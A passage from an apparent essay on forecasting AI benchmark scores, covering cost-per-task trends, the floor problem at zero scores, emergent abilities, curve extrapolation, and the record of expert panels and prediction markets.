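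A benchmark also contains puzzles that the system is much less likely to solve. If the chance per attempt is 1%, 16 attempts give only a 15% chance of success, and it takes about 300 to reach 95%. As spending grows, the system runs out of easy puzzles, and each of the remaining ones needs far more attempts. Returns probably diminish faster than this in practice, because a model often repeats its mistakes and doesn't always select the right answer from its attempts.

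Gundlach and colleagues, citing earlier research, assume that scores rise with the logarithm of test-time compute until they approach the ceiling. If a model scores 50% at \$1 a task and each tenfold increase in spending adds one logit, it would score 73% at \$10, 88% at \$100 and 95% at \$1,000. Reaching 85% would cost about \$54 a task.

Real curves can flatten sooner. ARC Prize's leaderboard draws a line through each model's results at different reasoning levels, and ARC Prize reports that these lines typically level off as thinking time increases. If a model's line levels off below the threshold, no budget will bring it to the threshold, and the forecaster has to wait for a better model.

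### From the first success to an affordable one

Suppose that on the date of the first success, the cheapest system to reach the threshold costs C per task, and that this cost then falls by a factor g each year. After y years, it is C ÷ g^y. Setting this equal to the budget c and taking logarithms gives

y = ln(C ÷ c) ÷ ln(g)

The date at the budget is y years after the first success. The table shows this wait for different gaps between the initial cost and the budget.

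| Initial cost ÷ budget | g = 5 | g = 10 | g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

A moderate error in the initial cost, C, doesn't change the forecast date much. If the cost falls by a factor of g = 10 each year, overstating C by a factor of two makes the date about four months too late. An error in g can matter much more. If C is 100 times the stated cost, the date is 20 months later with g = 5 than with g = 50.

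C should be the lowest cost at which anyone could have reached the threshold at the time. This may be well below what the first team spent, because a team trying to set a record has little reason to save money. On ARC-AGI-1, Vahdati and colleagues report that the cost of a high score fell 390-fold within a year, but they attribute much of the fall to systems running less computation in parallel. A forecaster who treated the whole fall as a yearly trend would greatly overestimate how fast costs would fall afterwards.

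### Price per token and cost per task

Companies charge for their models by the token, so

cost per task = price per token × tokens per task

If the price per token falls by a factor of 40 in a year while the number of tokens per task rises by a factor of five, the cost per task falls by a factor of only eight. Reasoning models can be cheaper per token than older models but more expensive per task, because they generate so many more tokens.

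Token use can also fall faster than cost. Epoch AI compares two models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens at its high reasoning setting, and in December 2025, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million at its low setting. Token use fell by a factor of more than eight, but GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell by a factor of only about three. At that pace, the cost would fall by a factor of about five in a year.

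Meanwhile, the cost of running the best models on benchmarks has risen, because developers have used bigger models and longer reasoning to achieve scores that were previously out of reach. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o3, which cost about \$3,000 per task on ARC-AGI at its most expensive setting. This is consistent with falling prices, because the cost of reaching a fixed score fell even as each new best score required a more expensive run.

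### Estimates of the annual fall

The fastest estimated declines are in price per token. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. Across six benchmarks and various levels of performance, the annual decline ranged from a factor of 9 to a factor of 900. The fastest declines were the most recent, so it was less clear that they would last. These figures are a poor guide to cost per task because they leave out the number of tokens each task uses.

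Gundlach and colleagues estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest prices on the market, which they recovered from archived web pages for April 2024 to November 2025. Then they regressed the logarithm of the cost on the date and the logit of the score, so the coefficient on the date gives the fall in cost at a fixed score. Their main estimates, which use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, are that the cost falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They had 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond but only 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, so the SWE-bench Verified estimate is much less certain.

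The researchers also tried to separate the causes. They used models that anyone can download and run, because sellers have little room to mark these up, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. They attributed a fall by a factor of about three each year to better algorithms. The rest came from hardware and competition. If competition has already removed most of the profit margin, its contribution can't continue for long.

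In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimates that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen somewhat faster, by a factor of 13 a year since 2023. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) break this down by subject, with costs falling by a factor of 16 to 19 a year on mathematics and 7 to 10 on game-based puzzles. The slower range may be the better guide for ARC-AGI, whose tasks have more in common with games than with mathematics exams.

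They also found that g isn't constant. The cost of a given score falls by a factor of 75 a year when a model first reaches it, but by a factor of 4.7 a year two years later. Companies may be able to charge a premium until competitors catch up. Gundlach and colleagues found something similar on GPQA Diamond, where the cost fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7 a year for the lowest.

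If g falls over time, small gaps close sooner than they would with a constant g. Suppose the logarithm of g falls linearly from ln(75) to ln(4.7) over two years and then stays there. A tenfold gap closes in about 7 months, compared with 11 months at a constant g of 13, and a hundredfold gap closes in about 16 months, compared with 22. A thousandfold gap takes about 32 months in both cases.

The most striking example in Roodman and Bye is the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, which fell 725-fold in just under 18 months, from 30 cents a question with o3 to 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna. That is about 80-fold a year, far above their own average. The starting date is also doubtful, because they date o3's release to January 31, 2025, and OpenAI didn't release it publicly until April.

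Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* points out that companies may also tune models to widely used benchmarks. The cost of a given score could therefore fall more slowly on hidden tasks than on those benchmarks.

### A much slower price index

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a far slower fall. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at a constant latent capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. At that rate, a factor of only 1.7 a year, a hundredfold gap would take nine years to close.

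The difference arises mainly because the index covers all models on sale, while a date at a budget depends on the cheapest system that reaches the threshold. Zhu also checked the cheapest models above two fixed levels of capability, and their prices fell by factors of only 1.6 and 2.3 a year. But several models had already passed both levels in January 2025, so the fastest price declines may have come earlier.

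| Source | What it measures | Annual fall | Wait for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Price per token at GPT-4's level on science questions | 40 times | 1.2 years |
| Roodman | Cheapest way of reaching a given score | 13 times | 1.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a given score | 5 to 10 times | 2.0 to 2.9 years |
| Zhu | Price per token at a given capability, across the market | 1.7 times | 9.0 years |

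The slow index also depends heavily on how far apart models are on the capability scale. Six of the benchmarks that anchor the scale showed signs that models might have seen the questions in training. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models (correlation 0.998), but under one treatment of measurement error it reduced the estimated annual fall in price from 59% to 32%. Two-step forecasts of benchmark scores use the same kind of scale, so they could have the same weakness even when they rank models correctly.

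Zhu also tried to estimate the price per completed task, but couldn't tell whether it was rising or falling. The central estimates ranged from a fall of 38% a year to a rise of 120%, and every interval included zero. Zhu withdrew a per-task result reported in an earlier version of the paper. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Roodman's study, so they are not evidence against the 13-fold fall that study found.

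For a limit on cost per task, a g between 5 and 13 therefore looks most reasonable, so a hundredfold gap would take about two to three years to close. The actual date could easily be several months earlier or later than the formula's answer, because prices fall in steps. Half of the fall in Zhu's index came in February and September 2025, when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026, the index didn't fall at all.

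### The budget at which people are better value

A forecaster can avoid picking an arbitrary budget by using the cost of paying a person to do the same work. Vahdati and colleagues estimate that the most efficient frontier models still cost 20 to 40 times as much as human effort on ARC tasks. If g is 10, that gap would take 1.3 to 1.6 years to close.

On open-ended work, whether an AI agent or a person is better value depends on how much is spent. In July 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposed measuring this with an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it. The measure assumes that agents make quick progress at first but run out of useful ideas sooner than people do, as they have in some earlier tests.

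METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It interviewed two prolific contributors, whose answers implied that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work. At \$150 an hour, that is \$2,400, which METR rounded to \$2,500. It then ran agents six times, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. After spending more than \$10,000, it estimated expenditure horizons of between \$0 and \$3,000. At the human rate, \$3,000 buys an improvement of about 1.2%.

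The apparent improvements from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came from random variation in training times and did not hold up in a repeat test. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real progress, though the project's maintainer would have accepted only about 70% of the best models' contributions.

These dollar figures are rough. The value of the contributors' time is uncertain, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs because the agents had continuous access to expensive hardware. METR expects that a more efficient setup would lower costs without greatly changing the horizons. Its measure also leaves out people working with AI, who may do better than either alone.

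Even if an agent can beat a person with \$1,000, running it twice doesn't double the gain. METR explains this with a model in which agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so further spending achieves little once an agent has found most of them. If future agents no longer have this limitation, the two curves may never cross, which would leave the expenditure horizon undefined.

### When the first success matters more

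Testing AI on a low budget is a poor way to judge what it can do at all, especially when the concern is risk. Chollet accepts that performance on a task is the right measure when doing that task is the end goal. A cyberattack harms its victim just as much if the attacker's AI was inefficient, and a well-funded attacker may pay a price that would be unreasonable for solving a puzzle.

An expensive success also tends to become affordable soon. Epoch AI imagines the first AI system that can perfectly copy the web interface of a complex economic model, at a cost of \$50,000. If the cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, as Epoch roughly estimates, it would reach \$500 in two to three years. Someone who tested systems only at \$500 would miss the success until then.

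The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* describes this as a challenge for anyone preparing for new AI capabilities. Models do better when evaluators spend more on them, and the cost of any given result then falls quickly, so an expensive test can give advance warning. With g between 5 and 13, spending a hundred times the normal budget gives a rough preview of what will be affordable in two to three years. The preview is incomplete because later models will also do things that current models can't do at any price.

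This is a good argument for a high budget, but the forecast should still state one. Nobody runs a test with unlimited money, so the date of the first success depends on how much someone is willing to spend. The ARC Prize leaderboard, for example, shows only systems that cost less than \$10,000 to run, which is about \$83 a task on a 120-task test. A more expensive system could pass 85% without appearing there. A forecaster who cares about the earliest success should state a limit high enough to include such a system.

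## The case that novel reasoning tasks defeat extrapolation

Forecasts rely on past results, whether or not they specify a budget. Critics of extrapolation object that a benchmark made of puzzles that current systems fail has no useful past results. The best score stays near zero, so there is no trend to extend. A new method often ends the failure, and forecasters can't tell from earlier scores when it will arrive or how much it will help. Once the scores show a trend, saturation may be only months away.

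This argument has a precedent in research on model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By that definition, nobody can predict such an ability just by extrapolating from smaller models. Much of the evidence on sudden jumps comes from experiments in which researchers know each model's size and often its training data. Someone forecasting from release dates knows less, so if trends break in these experiments, they can easily break in date forecasts too.

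### The floor problem

A score of zero has no logit, so a forecaster who wants to include a zero score has to replace it with a small positive number. The forecast then depends on the forecaster's choice of number.

A score of zero also doesn't show that a system has no chance of success. If a system has the same probability p of solving each of n tasks, independently, it fails all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The largest p for which this is still at least 5% is

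p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 120 tasks, p is about 2.5%, so a system that solves none of them may be unable to solve any task of that kind or may be able to solve about one in 40.

Suppose the best system scores zero on such a test in January and a new system scores 10% in July. A straight line on the logit scale reaches 85% about 16 months after July if the January system's true rate was 2.5%, but five months after July if it was 0.1%. If the July system had also scored zero, the results would be compatible with almost any slope.

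Adding tasks to a test lowers the upper limit on p only slowly, because the limit is roughly 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of tasks. A limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tasks. That is easy for arithmetic, where a program can write the questions, but expensive for puzzles that people have to design and check by hand.

### How steady progress can look sudden

Many reasoning tasks need a long series of correct steps and give no credit for a partly correct answer. On ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, one wrong cell makes the whole grid wrong. If a task takes L steps and a system gets each step right with probability r, independently of the others, then

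score = r^L

The table shows the result for tasks with 20 steps.

| Reliability per step | Score | Expected successes in 120 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 0.80 | 1% | 1.4 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 15 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 43 |
| 0.98 | 67% | 80 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 98 |

The score barely changes as the system's reliability rises from 0.70 to 0.80. It then climbs from 1% to 36% as reliability rises from 0.80 to 0.95, although the system may be improving no faster than before.

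Converting the scores to logits doesn't straighten this curve. Suppose the logit of the reliability per step rises at a constant pace, and reliability goes from 0.80 to 0.90 in six months. A line through the logits of the two benchmark scores reaches 85% nine months later. But a score of 85% requires a reliability of 99.2% per step, which would take 19 months at the same pace. The line is too steep because the first score is close to zero.

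The simple version leaves out that a system that misreads a real puzzle's rule will probably get many steps wrong at once. It also doesn't fit ARC-AGI-2. The logit of the benchmark's frontier score rose faster in late 2025 than earlier in the year, whereas steady progress on a fixed number of steps would have made it rise more and more slowly.

### Whether the jumps are real

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used the same kind of calculation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) to argue that most reported jumps come from the choice of scoring rule. They started from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text and falls smoothly as models grow. As loss falls, the chance of getting one token right rises smoothly, but the chance of getting a whole sequence right can stay near zero and then rise sharply.

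"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy seemed to jump at a certain model size when only completely correct answers counted, but the same answers showed smooth improvement when scored by how many changes each would need to be correct. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance, so their earlier scores of zero had come from using too few questions.

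Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, and found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. On tasks where the performance of Google's LaMDA models had seemed to jump, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error in a model's probabilities.

This would let forecasters track partial progress while the official score was still zero. They would still have to work out how partial progress turns into complete answers, because the official score would jump just as sharply. They would also need the models' answers or probabilities, which companies don't always release. For most of the model families with claimed jumps, the 2023 study had to rely on published results.

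Later studies found jumps in performance that remained when the scoring rule changed. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and compared their pretraining loss with their results on 12 datasets. On eight datasets, results improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and school math problems in English and Chinese, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

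For the two sets of exam questions, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that models gave to the correct answer, and it too began to rise only once the loss was low enough. The Brier score, however, was already improving at higher losses. Du and colleagues argue that a better Brier score doesn't always mean a model has improved at the task.

Some tasks may also be impossible until a model reaches some minimum capacity. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. Both papers are evidence that real jumps exist, but they can't show how common jumps are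 in frontier models, because the first uses a specially built problem and the second uses a few small models.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They trained hundreds of small models that differed only in size and random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, with some models able to add the longer numbers and others mostly unable to.

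The share of models in the successful cluster rose gradually with model size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could still see a sudden breakthrough, because one model could land in the lower cluster and the next larger one in the upper cluster. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error. No model below a certain size succeeded, but that size was well below the one at which most models did.

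On this account, individual models can make real jumps even though the probability of a jump changes smoothly. A forecaster should therefore estimate the chance of success by each date, since a single frontier model may be lucky or unlucky. It is uncertain how much luck matters for the largest models, because training hundreds of them would cost far too much. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also takes a middle position, concluding that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others.

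### How often scores follow scale

Even when scores don't jump, they may not follow a predictable curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of language models. On 18 of them (39%), the score was close to a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the pretraining loss. On the other 28, scores followed an S-curve, rose and fell, showed no trend, varied too much to fit, or got worse as the loss fell.

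The 39% figure is a slightly unfair measure of saturation forecasting, because the test fitted a straight line, while forecasters expect an S-curve and have ways of fitting one. It also comes from a single set of models. However, the test only checked whether a line described existing scores, and a line that does may still give bad forecasts.

The same task can show different trends in different experiments. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which used different models and a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because the models tested covered too narrow a range of losses. A forecaster with only a few months of scores can easily have the same problem.

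Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced part of the difficulty to the wrong answers in multiple-choice tests. They measured how closely the result on each question correlated with training compute in five model families. On the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, which is unrelated to ARC-AGI, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the result was the log-probability of the correct answer. That share fell to 40% when they counted only the listed options and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one. Converting the results to right-or-wrong accuracy weakened the relationship further.

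This happens because a model can assign more probability to the correct answer and still choose a wrong one. Suppose a smaller model gives the correct option 20% and a wrong option 10%, while a larger model gives them 30% and 35%. The larger model fails a question that the smaller one may have got right. The Brier score did not restore the lost predictability, which weakens the case for continuous scoring as a general remedy. ARC-AGI has no answer options, so this particular problem doesn't affect it.

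Some of the disorder may come from too little tuning. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that small models give regular trends in pretraining loss only if researchers tune the training settings very carefully. They could not find a reliable trend with 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size. The trend was clear but imprecise with 64 combinations, and accurate with 256. But pretraining loss is easier to predict than task scores. They also repeat the 39% figure for tasks and warn that extrapolation compounds small errors.

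*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports the best recent result for extrapolation. It trained a neural network on the histories of publicly available models to predict their later accuracy on 66 tasks. The average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. The network also worked on model families and tasks it had not seen before. However, it used each model's earlier scores, which a benchmark at the floor lacks.

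A close fit to early data can also be misleading. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) fitted curves to the first 80,000 steps of a training run and extended them to 1.4 million steps. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, every curve fitted the early data with an R² above 0.9. But the curve based on pretraining loss overshot by about 9 percentage points, while one based on a measure derived from expert solutions to the task itself missed by 0.3 points.

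### Choosing tasks because models fail them

Designers of hard benchmarks often discard the tasks that current models can solve, which can make the first scores understate the models' ability. Suppose a designer writes 1,000 tasks, and the best model has a 30% chance of solving each one. The designer runs the model once and throws out the roughly 300 tasks it solves. The model's score on the remaining tasks is zero by construction, but it would score about 30% if it tried them again.

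Testing each task several times before discarding it removes most of this effect. But the remaining tasks are still selected for the weaknesses of the particular models used for screening, so a new model with different weaknesses may score much higher even if it is no better overall. For both reasons, scores on a new benchmark can at first rise faster than AI improves in general.

Selection can also have the opposite effect. Once several rounds of selection have removed the tasks models can do, those left may need a method nobody has invented. Scores of zero don't distinguish between the two cases. Because researchers replace each saturated benchmark with a harder one, the benchmark people most want a forecast for usually has the least data.

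### New methods and targeted training

Reasoning models are the clearest recent example of a new method changing a trend. At the pace Ho and colleagues estimated for the period before April 2024, models would have needed about 27 months after GPT-5, instead of 14, to reach 85% on the imaginary benchmark described earlier.

A new method can affect a single benchmark much more than the general trend, as when the o3 preview scored 88% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024. The effects of new methods may average out in a broad trend, as extrapolators expect, but that doesn't help much in forecasting a benchmark that depends heavily on one skill models lack.

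Forecasters may notice a change in pace soon after it happens. In simulations with realistic noise, the method used by Ho and colleagues detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months if every model sped up, though it also produced false alarms. That would be quick enough for a trend lasting years, but it is a long time for a benchmark about to saturate.

Scores can also jump because companies train for a test's format once it is public. Zhao and colleagues showed how strong this effect can be in a second experiment, with a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family. They reset part of the model to random values 80 times and retrained each copy on a mixture of news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. With 5% MMLU questions, most copies scored close to zero because they didn't produce answers in a valid form. At 10%, the copies' scores split into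 two clusters. Above 20%, every copy scored at least about 25%, the rate expected from guessing.

Much of that jump came from learning how to answer, but someone looking only at the scores could have mistaken it for a gain in knowledge. Keeping the test questions secret wouldn't prevent this, because a company can write its own practice questions in the same format. Companies can practice for ARC-AGI in the same way, and ARC Prize suspects this has happened with ARC-AGI-3.

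This training can make a trend look more reliable than it is. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites earlier research in which training on the test task made scores look more predictable but also made its effects hard to separate from those of time. If newer models have had more training on the task, part of their seemingly steady progress comes from a change in what companies choose to train for. A forecast then depends partly on when companies will start training for a new benchmark, which past scores on that benchmark can't show.

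### What combining benchmarks can fix

Extrapolators reply that while models score zero on the new benchmark, their latent capability keeps rising, as measured by other tests. A forecaster can extend that trend instead of one on the new benchmark, and widen the interval to allow for the uncertainty.

Extrapolation works fairly well when a benchmark already has many scores. Ho and colleagues' equation accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures measure how well the equation fits known scores, so its forecasts would be less accurate.

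When a benchmark is at the floor, however, the forecaster knows neither its difficulty nor its slope. Suppose GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, solves none of 120 tasks. If its true success rate is at most 2.5%, the logit of its score has to rise by at least 5.4 to reach 85%, so capability has to rise by at least 5.4 divided by the slope. If capability grows by 0.55 units a year, the wait is at least 4.9 years for a slope of 2, 2.5 years for a slope of 4 and 15 months for a slope of 8. The wait has no upper limit for any of these slopes, because the true success rate may be far below 2.5%.

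On ARC-AGI-2, a forecast from two of the first non-zero scores was only about a month late. The models, o3 and GPT-5, scored about 3% and 9.9%, and their estimated capabilities are 2.51 and 2.65, although the reasoning settings behind the scores and the capability estimates don't match exactly. Fitting the equation to those two models gives a slope of about 9 and a forecast of 85% in late May 2026. GPT-5.5 reached 85% in April.

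However, xAI's Grok 4 also has an estimated capability of 2.51, and it scored about 16%. With Grok 4 in place of o3, the slope is negative, and the equation predicts that more capable models will score lower.

Another way to get scores above zero is to make the tasks easier by a controlled amount. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes showing models part of a correct solution, or letting a stronger model influence their choice of tokens. The pattern of scores across hint levels and models then gives an estimate of results without hints. The researchers used this method to predict accuracy at larger amounts of compute, and they expect it to help with abilities that emerge on longer tasks as well.

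Forecasting from a model's success with hints may be harder on ARC-AGI. The best model has no stronger model to help it, so the hints would have to come from the solutions. In a puzzle where the main difficulty is finding the rule, a hint that reveals part of the rule may remove most of what the benchmark is meant to test. Success with the hint could then be a poor guide to success without it.

Forecasters can also roughly estimate scores before anyone runs the benchmark. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) tested how well language models could predict benchmark scores from written descriptions alone. GPT-5 did best, with an average error of about 15 percentage points. An error that large could hide the difference between a benchmark where scores are still at the floor and one where they have already begun to rise.

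That leaves a wider interval, which is appropriate when every score so far is zero, but the interval may run from next year to decades away. A forecaster who had waited for GPT-5 Pro's 18.3% on ARC-AGI-2 in October 2025 before trusting the trend would have had about six and a half months' notice of the first verified score of 85%.

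## The case for expert panels and prediction markets

When a benchmark's scores are still at the floor, a forecaster can ask people for predictions instead of fitting a curve. People have information that past scores don't contain. They may have heard that a company is about to release a model, or know which benchmarks companies compete on. They can also read a contest's rules and judge whether a new method would meet them. Supporters of panels and markets argue that combining many such judgments gives a better forecast than one expert or one fitted line.

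Forecasters sometimes already know the result they are asked to predict. In the comments on Jacob Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), a participant in two forecasting contests admitted knowing GPT-4's score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, many months before it was public, and said they had skipped the MMLU questions for that reason. Another reader wished they had taken part, because the forecasts would have been more accurate. A third replied that people who test unreleased models owe the company secrecy.

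### How many forecasts become one number

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a regular panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of forecasting events of all kinds). The institute reports the median, which is the middle answer when the answers are ranked. If five experts forecast scores of 5%, 10%, 14%, 40% and 60%, the median is 14% and the average is 26%. One wild guess can't move the median much, but the median also hides that two of the five expected a breakthrough.

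On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, people enter a probability distribution for a score or a date and can revise it until the question closes. The site averages these distributions, giving more weight to recent ones, and displays the median of the combined distribution. If half the forecasters expect a score of about 10% and the other half about 50%, the combined distribution has two peaks, which show the disagreement. Good Judgment Open, a similar site, often divides the possible scores into brackets and combines the probabilities that people give to each bracket.

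Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money called mana. A "yes" share pays one mana if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 0.16 implies a 16% chance. A trader who believes the chance is 30% expects to gain 0.14 mana per share and so has a reason to buy, and buying pushes the price up. The price stops rising when nobody thinks the shares are underpriced, or when everyone who thinks so has run out of mana.

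Traders lose mana when they are wrong. Other platforms can use a proper scoring rule, which gives people their best expected score when they state what they really believe. One such rule, the Brier score, gives a stated probability q a penalty of (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 70% can expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.25 for exaggerating to 90%.

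### The 2021 forecasts for MATH

In August 2021, Steinhardt's research group commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was then 6.9%. As Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in*, the forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 30, 2022, but the best score on that date was 50.3%. They had not expected scores above 50% until 2025.

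They also predicted 57.1% on MMLU, where the best score was about 68%, and their forecast for a video benchmark was somewhat too low. On the fourth benchmark, which tests whether image classifiers can cope with deliberately misleading changes to pictures, progress was a little slower than they forecast.

The record MATH score came from a model called Minerva, whose developers published it on the day the question settled. If the question had settled a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The size of the miss therefore depended partly on timing. But regardless of timing, the forecasters were wrong to give almost no probability to a score near 50%.

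Hypermind's forecasters had some excuses. The prize pool was only \$5,000 per benchmark, spread over four years, and the software limited how wide a range they could enter. To see whether better conditions would help, Steinhardt had paid about \$2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong track record, for a forecast of the best MATH score in 2026. The group used software without that limit but gave about a 75% chance that the best score would be no higher than 50.3% even by then. Eli Lifland, another experienced forecaster, called his own prediction for 2022 "quite poor" and thought the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even with better software.

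Researchers in the field would probably have done no better. Steinhardt had been surprised by how much progress the forecasters predicted, and at least one person had told his group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. A reader of his review suggested checking how quickly scores had risen on earlier benchmarks just after their release. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, which would have justified a much wider range for MATH.

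The second year's forecasts were more accurate. In July 2022, Steinhardt listed possible sources of improvement, estimated how much each might add, and then published his own forecasts for June 30, 2023. The best MATH score by that date was 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, and the best MMLU score was somewhat above his median for that benchmark. He judged that the Metaculus community had done slightly better than he had.

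Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. In the summer of 2022, their median forecast for the following year was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing methods would already give 74.2%. His calculation correctly suggested that the median was too low, and a fitted curve leaves out this kind of reasoning. Hypermind also showed forecasters the current scores, and one participant suspected that this had lowered the predictions of those who were less informed.

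### Superforecasters and specialists

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022, a tournament about threats to humanity with 169 superforecasters and specialists. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which had known outcomes by the time of the institute's review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what AI systems actually achieved. QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

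| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists gave every outcome in the table a higher probability than the other group did, but still below 50%. Both groups overestimated progress on the climate technology questions, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology in general.

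New information greatly changed the forecasts for MATH. In the first stage of the tournament, around the time the Minerva result came out, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 score was only 55%, though they later raised their forecasts. Steinhardt suggests the specialists may have looked better at first only because they heard about Minerva sooner.

Median forecasts across participants were about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but they did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. That comparison covers all 38 questions, many of them about things that change slowly, which favours the simple rule. The result still counts against the claim that human judgment generally improves on extrapolation.

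### A better year

The strongest evidence that people can forecast benchmark scores well comes from a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. The survey collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of them with some professional or academic experience in AI. Half expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so the group was unlikely to underestimate progress out of scepticism. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results. A RE-Bench score of 1 matches a human expert baseline, and the scores are not percentages.

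| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very difficult mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The starting scores include o3's results where available. AI Digest added these after some people had already answered using the older figures. The older figure for FrontierMath was 2%.

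Knowledge about companies can mislead forecasters. On Cybench, many forecasters thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because evidence that their models were good at hacking might attract scrutiny. The median forecast was 20 points too low. On SWE-bench Verified, some forecasters argued that companies work hard to score well because they feature the benchmark in their announcements. Epoch AI thinks this argument was sound, but the median forecast was 7 points too high. Pimpale and colleagues' fitted curve had given 87% for almost the same date, so on this benchmark the forecasters' error was nearly the same as the curve's, despite their knowledge about companies.

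A few people forecast RE-Bench scores above the highest possible score, which Epoch AI estimates is about 1.82. The overall result was a median, so these forecasts had little effect on it.

### Fifteen hard programming problems

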